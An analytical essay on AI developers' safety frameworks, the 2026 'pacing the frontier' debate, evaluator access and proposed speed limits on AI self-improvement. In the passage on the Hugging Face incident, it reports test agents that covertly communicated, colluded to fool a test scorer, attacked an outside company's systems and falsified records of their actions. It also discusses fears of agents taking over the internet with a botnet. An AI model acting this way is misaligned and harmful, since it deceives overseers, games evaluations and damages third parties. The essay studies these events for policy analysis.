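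If another leading developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and three conditions then apply:

1. OpenAI judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to show this.

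Fortune (2025) reported that the clause attracted criticism as soon as it appeared. The third condition stops OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to a careless rival's level, but lets it come close. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 10 on some scale and the rival's rated 3, OpenAI could lower its own to 4.

The first condition is stricter, at least for accidents. Criminals who can already download a model that helps them hack hospitals gain little from a second one. But if each poorly guarded model has an independent 5% chance of escaping its developer's control, a second one raises the chance of at least one escape from 5% to 9.75%. A rival's carelessness is therefore a much better excuse for relaxing safeguards against criminals than safeguards against the model itself.

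OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's version 3.0 both make exceptions for competition, but OpenAI's is stronger when nobody can tell what the other companies are doing, which is most of the time. OpenAI must keep its safeguards in place unless it has proof that a rival is careless, whereas Anthropic may continue without delay unless it has strong evidence about its rivals.

### A trigger goes off

OpenAI's framework had a real test in August 2026. If a model reaches the Critical level in hacking, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

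OpenAI didn't complete the update in time. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical ability in GPT-6 Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and continued the rest. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as a requirement of the framework.

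On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and the company said it would revise the framework. New monitoring was adding roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the models it covered. The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and judged its safeguards good enough for release.

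The promise clearly affected what OpenAI did. The company had a written threshold and told the public within a day that it might have crossed it. OpenAI did not use the competitor clause as an excuse in any of the three announcements, although it was in a close race at the time.

But the "halt" was narrower than most readers would have expected, because work that met the new rules continued. OpenAI itself wrote those rules, decided that Astra satisfied them and approved the release. It planned to have government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model, but they had no power to stop the release.

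The two-week pause had a different cause. During a test, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI wasn't monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. The accident may have slowed OpenAI as much as the promise did.

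### What a promise that yields is worth

A promise affects the race only if it changes what rivals expect or what they stand to gain. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five factors that make AI developers more likely to cooperate on safety. The stag hunt shows how each one works. If p is the chance that Birch will be careful, Alder expects 3p from being careful and 2p + (1 − p) from hurrying, so Alder does better by being careful when p is above 50%. The table changes one payoff at a time.

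| Factor | What it means | Change in the example | Chance of a careful rival that Alder needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each expects the other to be careful | None, but p itself rises | 50% |
| Shared upside | Both gain more if both are careful | 3 becomes 4 | 33% |
| Low exposure | Being careful alone costs less | 0 becomes 0.5 | 33% |
| Low advantage | Hurrying past a careful rival gains less | 2 becomes 1 | 33% |
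| Shared downside | Both lose more if both hurry | 1 becomes 0.5 | 33% |

A unilateral promise mainly builds trust. A conditional promise can also reduce the company's exposure, because the company doesn't have to stay careful when its rivals don't. It reduces a rival's advantage from cutting corners too, if the rival expects others to follow. OpenAI's competitor clause could therefore support cooperation, even though it looks like a loophole. This works only on rivals that benefit from OpenAI's caution and want it to continue.

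Askell, Brundage and Hadfield also recommend correcting the mistaken belief that developers' interests conflict more than they do. Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0 may have reinforced that belief. Anthropic said it expected other developers to carry on without strong safeguards, which gave them a reason to expect the same of each other. The forecast may have been honest, and a company shouldn't hide its forecasts, but announcing it probably made trust harder to build.

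A promise that a company can drop under competitive pressure is a poor guarantee for the public, because it fails in a close race with a careless rival, when people most need protection. It still has some value. OpenAI had to explain itself in August because the threshold was in writing, and a company that has to announce it is lowering its safeguards may decide not to.

According to GovAI, companies' published safety frameworks have also provided a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Violations carry fines of up to $1 million each, a tiny sum for the leading companies.

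The companies can also limit what the law covers. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how it meets its legal duties, and described its Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond them. Anthropic also uses separate documents to address legal requirements that differ from its own policy. A company could therefore break a promise that is stricter than the law without breaking the law.

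A company that wanted rivals to believe a conditional promise could improve on all three texts fairly easily. It could start out careful and relax only after an outside body confirmed that a named rival had fallen below a published standard. It could also agree to give notice, say 60 days, before any change to the promise took effect. This would give rivals time to respond and prevent the company from changing the promise as soon as it became inconvenient.

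## Agreements to slow down together

A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival that doesn't. In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies began to talk publicly about slowing down together, which they called "pacing the frontier". By December they had agreed on outside safety checks, but not on how fast AI development should go.

### Pacing, pausing and banning

Pacing slows the growth of AI capabilities, while a pause stops it for a time and a ban forbids some kinds of AI indefinitely. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Senator Bernie Sanders wants to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal.

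The best models have recently gained about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index. They would gain 7 points over the next year if every company either worked at half speed or paused for six months and then worked at full speed for six. Working at half speed would give safety researchers a steady series of slightly better models to study, while a pause would leave them with the same models for six months, followed by six months of rapid improvement.

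Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers a pause a blunder, because companies might have to resume from a worse position. Leicht also separates pacing from safety rules, because slower progress gives people who defend computer networks more time to prepare even if no company has to meet a new safety standard. That extra time could be a reason for someone who wants AI to advance quickly to support pacing, since a serious accident might lead politicians to do something much harsher.

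*Coordinated pausing*, an earlier proposal by Alaga and Schuett, would have companies pause only after tests found dangerous abilities in a model. The model's developer would pause the work that led to those abilities, its competitors would pause similar work, and they would resume once they had adequate safeguards. Pacing starts before anyone has found a particular danger, so it is harder to say when it should end.

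### Why Amodei wanted to slow down

Some staff supported the idea before their employers took it up. A statement in favour of pacing had been signed by 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies by 28 July 2026, 267 of them anonymously, according to the copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on 12 September and gave two reasons for slowing down.

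The first reason was recursive self-improvement. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He added that this process could move faster than people's ability to understand and control it. METR later found that AI was helping Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

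The second was the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on hacking tasks and had meant to keep them isolated from each other. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and worked together to fool the program that scored the test. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the scoring worked. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and some falsified small parts of the records of their actions.

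Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable". This makes the details less certain than the main events. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted METR's count of the attackers and called the incident a "warning shot".

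Amodei argued that agents with similar faults and greater abilities could do catastrophic damage, and worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of them could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This timeline is a guess, and OpenAI could fix much of what went wrong in July without slowing down, for instance by isolating its agents better. But Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, counts a new case of agents exceeding their instructions every week or two from late August to mid-October. Although some of these cases may have happened before the fixes, they make it harder to dismiss the July failures as one company's bad luck.

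### Three steps

Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

1. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators with employee-like access, who check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
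3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

The third step could begin with a modest agreement. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) sets out Amodei's levels of global agreement. The easiest is a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing every model before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improvement harder still. Amodei compares such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side enough to deter the other. The comparison is imperfect because satellites could count missile silos but can't see what a data centre is computing.

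By November the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed. He accepts that until China agrees to more than a hotline, the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down.

### What the other companies promised

The heads of three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours of its publication. Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right," and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct and the details needed work, but neither made any promises.

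Sam Altman agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development. He called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He also said the company didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety.

Berkowitz noted the next day that the companies had yet to agree on what "slow" meant. They also had political reasons to sound cautious, since elections were 51 days away and members of Congress were demanding action. Supporting a slowdown may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

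### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Musk's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

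1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that stop them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure problems get fixed.

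The accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the text allows the measures to become law eventually.

None of the four layers limits speed. A company could double its rate of progress and still comply, as long as its controls kept working. According to Parekh's newsletter *AI* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had disagreed with Amodei's call for pacing earlier that month. He could sign the accord without changing his position. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord could still help with pacing later, because an auditor who already works inside a company could also check whether it obeys a speed limit.

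### Evaluators move in

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members. They have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The company compares the team to the government examiners who work inside large banks, but unlike those examiners, who have legal powers, METR has only what Anthropic has agreed to.

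Anthropic believes evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. But one of its other evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, set up a business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to help clients use Claude, which is in some tension with that rule.

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. For the assessment of Anthropic's research that METR published on 5 November, Anthropic had a broader right to remove anything that wasn't already public.

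OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, which all specialize in studying AI models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the agreements give them less access than Altman had promised. OpenAI didn't mention that promise and presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which sets an easier standard. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so the access may grow.

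### What Anthropic did and what Amodei proposed

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, proposed five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. Amodei also listed steps that Anthropic had already taken or was about to take. News reports combined the two lists, but the proposals are much stricter than the steps.

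| Subject | Anthropic's own steps | What Amodei wants the law to require |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Publishes periodic risk reports | An assessment each time a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents |
| Testing | Lets METR and others test its models | Mandatory tests by government or licensed testers, and a government power to block releases and internal use |
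| Evaluators | Admitted a METR team in October | Employee-like access at every frontier company |
| Self-improvement | Waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research | A wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could lengthen |
| Pacing | Delayed training its next model and paused general releases of new frontier models | No training or deployment past certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards |

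Amodei describes Anthropic's steps as experiments, so the company can end them without breaking a promise. Staff may also use a new model for safety and security work during the 14 days.

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident caused the delay. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. It has used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Dozens of its technical staff have moved from capabilities to safety and security, and over a hundred more are moving.

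Amodei considers six weeks a lot, since the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the forecasting group AI Futures Project that the delay holds back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. But if it's roughly right, the delay shortens Anthropic's lead very little, and moving a hundred people to safety work probably matters more than the delay.

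### What a speed limit would have to measure

Amodei's speed limit forbids a company from using a significantly more capable model to improve future models until the waiting period ends. Its staff can keep using the older model in the meantime.

Suppose that Alder's new model lets its researchers work r times as fast as the old one. During a wait of w days, they get through only w/r days' worth of work at the new speed, so the wait costs them

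w(1 − 1/r) days.

If r is 1.5, a 14-day wait delays research by about 5 days and a 75-day wait delays it by 25. If r is 3, the delays rise to 9 and 50 days. The limit therefore slows research more as AI gets better at it, which is when Amodei most wants a slowdown. It also caps how often a new model can help build the next one. Even if building a model took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only four rounds a year, while a 14-day wait would allow 26.

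To enforce the limit, an inspector has to know when the waiting period begins. Companies save many versions of a model during training, and researchers could start using a nearly finished one before the period begins. A company could also declare a model finished early, keep training it during the waiting period, and then treat the improved version as the same model.

The inspector also has to decide which models are "significantly" more capable. If the threshold were 3 points on Epoch's index, Alder could improve its model by 2 points at a time and never have to wait. Comparing each model with the best one that had already completed its wait would prevent this. But a general index might miss the models that matter most, such as Anthropic's Model 2, which stood out mainly at diagnosing research problems.

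The hardest thing to check is what people use the model for. Much research improves both safety and capabilities, as training with human feedback did, so a company could describe almost any project as safety work. It could also have the new model write training data for an older model, which its researchers may use freely. Embedded evaluators could inspect the records, but six people can't follow the work of thousands of agents; METR's investigators struggled with about 1,300 transcripts.

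A regulator could instead try to limit the speed-up, for example by letting AI no more than double the pace of research. But even with extensive access to Anthropic, METR found that much of the evidence about the speed-up had several plausible interpretations. Neither METR's researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it.

One of the two alternatives to speed limits that Leicht describes is to limit inputs, the resources, such as computing power, that a company can spend on improving AI. Input limits are easy to measure but also fairly easy to game, for instance by labelling research as customer service. A single cut also slows progress only temporarily, so a regulator would have to keep tightening the limit to keep progress slow. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year, a company that halves its training budget reaches each capability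 about seven and a half months late, and then advances as fast as before. If they cut it to a sixteenth each year, the delay is only three months.

A safety gate stops a company until it meets a safety standard, so someone has to judge whether the company has met the standard. Careful judges can disagree, as METR and Anthropic did over the early-warning threshold.

A company could also limit its own speed. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that a company work out how fast it can safely advance, and then promise not to go faster. The promise would lapse if keeping it meant falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor, so the company would have to measure how cautious its competitors are as well as how fast it is advancing.

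### China and regulatory capture

David Sacks, a former Trump official, argued that a slowdown would let adversaries with no such scruples catch up. He also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, the public would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt by companies to shape the rules to suit themselves.

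The worry about China is serious, because even a moderate speed limit could use up much of the American lead. Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, or two fifths to two thirds of a three- to five-month lead. The same wait would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, which could use up the whole lead.

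These estimates are very uncertain, and the loss would be smaller if Chinese companies depend on copying American ones. Amodei thinks the lead is longer, up to six to twelve months, and would protect it with tighter export controls. On that estimate, the United States could wait without losing its lead. But a country that wanted to slow down by several years would need China's agreement.

The charge of regulatory capture is weaker. A waiting period most burdens the company with the best model, so it is a poor way for a leader to protect itself. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that states should remain free to pass stricter laws, and that obeying an AI law shouldn't protect a company from being sued for harm. An industry that had captured its regulator would probably want the opposite on both points. Anthropic has also partly met Sacks's dare by adopting its own 14-day wait, though this is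 far shorter than the wait it wants everyone to accept.

Still, companies could gain from pacing. They spend enormous sums trying to outdo each other, and a rule that made them all spend less might raise their profits. A sound safety rule could have this effect too, so companies' support for a rule doesn't settle whether it is a good one.

### Who should decide?

A voluntary slowdown also raises the question of why the heads of AI companies should choose the pace of a technology that affects everyone. They alone would decide how much to slow down and when to speed up again, and neither people waiting for a medicine nor people who fear losing their jobs would have a say.

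Amodei accepts much of this. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Amodei's essay warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves. Under his proposal, an agency could lengthen the waiting period, and the government could block a model through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. A law made this way would have a much better claim to public consent than an agreement among executives, although Amodei, who outlined the proposal, is one of those executives.

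The Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and their leaders have called for a bill. Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, so for the next two years a speed limit probably needs either Trump's consent or many Republican votes.

### Is pacing too weak?

The AI Futures Project supports waiting periods but thinks Amodei's are much too short. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept its 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later.

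The disagreement is mostly about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and hopes for an extra year or two. Lifland thinks making them very small will take many years of slowdown. The AI Futures Project would therefore stop AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious. It would then negotiate an international deal. If China was determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

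If safety needs ten more years, as this plan assumes, the plan makes more sense than Amodei's, because a delay of two months would be almost worthless. But stopping first gives up part of the lead before anyone knows whether China will respond. Amodei's measures require less trust, and they would let companies and inspectors practise slowing down while mistakes still do little harm.

People who want a slowdown also disagree about whether governments are ready to impose one. The AI Futures Project believes the US government could require American companies to pace development now, with little time to set up the system. Leicht thinks most ways of slowing development are almost unworkable today, but expects politicians to try anyway. Without a workable method, they might close a laboratory or two or ban new models outright.

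### Antitrust law

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably, and an agreement to improve products more slowly could well do that. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claimed, the Associated Press reported, that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement.

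The subscribers have to show that the companies made an agreement, because each company is free to slow down by itself. Four executives supporting the same idea on the same day may look suspicious, but Musk and Hassabis endorsed it vaguely and didn't promise to do anything, which should help them in court.

An agreement to slow down might violate antitrust law even if its motive is good. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The engineers had argued that low bids would lead to dangerous work, but the Court did not accept this as a reason to suppress competition. Antitrust law can also cover agreements about the pace of technology. In 1969 American carmakers settled a case in which the government accused them of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment.

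Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could talk about safety. Altman's view is that they don't need to wait for it. He is right about anything a company can do alone, such as letting in evaluators or delaying a model, but two companies that want to agree on when to start their next training runs may have to wait.

A law limiting the pace of AI development would largely avoid the problem. Companies are generally allowed to lobby for such a law together, and each could then obey it without making any agreement with the others.

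### Would the restraint last?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can keep each other to a slower pace if they prefer it to a race and would soon notice and respond to a breach. The arrangements of autumn 2026 have made companies more likely to notice one. METR published its first results three weeks after Anthropic announced the new access. That is much shorter than the six-month lag in the earlier example, where mutual pacing could last despite the lag even when the danger only slightly outweighed the gains from racing. METR also works with OpenAI, so it could eventually tell each company that the other was keeping to a limit without revealing how the other's models worked.

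But the companies haven't agreed on a limit for METR to check. If OpenAI improved its models twice as fast next year, it wouldn't break any promise to Anthropic. Evaluators could check whether Anthropic follows its 14-day wait, but that rule binds only Anthropic, and only while the experiment lasts.

A legal waiting period for every American frontier company, with evaluators inside each, would come much closer to meeting the conditions. It would replace the threat of renewed racing with a penalty, so companies wouldn't have to trust each other as much. It wouldn't bind Moonshot or DeepSeek, and American companies would have good reason to demand its repeal once a Chinese model caught up.
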